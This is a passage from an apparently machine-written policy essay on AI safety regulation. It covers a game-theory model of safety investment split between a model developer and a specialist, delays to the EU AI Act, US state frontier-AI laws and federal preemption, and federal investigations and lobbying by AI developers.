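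In the simplest example, two companies split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, and a company that adds *x* units pays *x*². With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25 units, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4. The product already has a safety of 0.5, but the developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist, which has to reach 0.4 before it can sell anything. The developer's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending on safety, so it gains 0.0125 overall. The product's safety falls to 0.4. Without the rule, the developer would not have done this, because the specialist would have added only 0.25.

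| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the finished product | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **None** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **0.25** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Also setting a minimum for the developer can prevent this, as in the third row. So can a stricter rule for the finished product, provided the specialist doesn't give up. Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires only if it requires no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. A rule that applies only to the developer never backfires in their model. Under their assumptions about costs, if both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule, at least one weak rule for specialists would backfire.

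In the last row, each company earns 0.25 from safety after costs, compared with 0.1875 with no rule. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. The developer knows this and would not keep its promise either. A binding rule solves the problem, so even companies that care only about profit may want one.

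The four laws apply to developers of general-purpose models, so they avoid the design that backfires here. But the state laws let each developer set its own minimum, which gives the specialist little assurance. Laufer and colleagues' model also leaves out important risks. It includes only one developer, so it does not cover a race between developers. It also assumes that companies always obey the minimum and that adapting a general-purpose model never makes it less safe, although the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes does.

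### Whether governments are racing each other

The EU has postponed another part of the AI Act, its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Christoph, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. National Law Review reports that the final version moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 and added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

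The delay doesn't look like an attempt to attract AI developers. The enforcement date did not change for the rules on general-purpose models, which frontier developers care about most. Those rules also apply to any company that offers its models in the EU, so a developer can't avoid them by moving to San Francisco unless it also gives up its European customers. The EU may have wanted to help European businesses that use AI compete with American ones, but missing standards are also a plausible reason for the delay.

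Pressure from Washington could still weaken enforcement. Bloomberg notes that President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies and that formal proceedings could increase tensions. By the end of 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic despite this pressure, but had fined neither.

The US government has also tried to weaken the states' rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards to replace them. Unlike the federal minimum for pollution, which states can exceed, this proposal would stop states from setting stricter rules even though the federal government requires almost nothing. Under its own terms, SB 53 would not apply wherever federal law overrides it.

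An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030 and applied to companies with over $100 million in revenue. According to a California Assembly analysis, the audit requirement was removed and the threshold raised to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York then adopted the same revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Even the original $30 million fine would have been slightly less than the $34 million gain from a week's head start.

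New York's retreat seems more likely to have come from lobbying and a wish to match California than from a race to the bottom, which makes it closer to Magnuson's race to the middle. The state's law covers models that companies deploy or operate there, wherever they have their offices, so lower fines give a developer little reason to move to New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the changes as the result of negotiations between the governor and lawmakers.

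Illinois then copied the earlier laws and added the audits that California had dropped. A developer normally has one safety framework for the whole country, so an audit in Illinois can also benefit people in states that don't require one. This resembles the California effect in car exhaust standards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three similar laws have in effect created a national standard. Levi and colleagues, by contrast, call the state laws a "patchwork".

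### Federal investigations and lobbying

Congress has passed no comparable law, but federal officials can investigate developers under their existing powers. Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation that included OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate investigation into the attack. A Senate investigation can embarrass a company and force it to hand over documents but can't fine it, while the FTC can take a company to court.

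Developers have lobbied for regulation as well as against it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before writing its thin compliance framework. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. OpenAI may want its rivals to be as careful as it is, which would fit Laufer and colleagues' finding that a binding rule can benefit the companies it binds. But a national law could also spare OpenAI from stricter state laws. Backing a particular bill that included outside inspectors and fines large enough to matter would be better evidence of its motives.

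To guard against a weak federal law, the Illinois bill would let developers follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules required independent audits at least as strict. Congress could override that condition along with the rest of the act.
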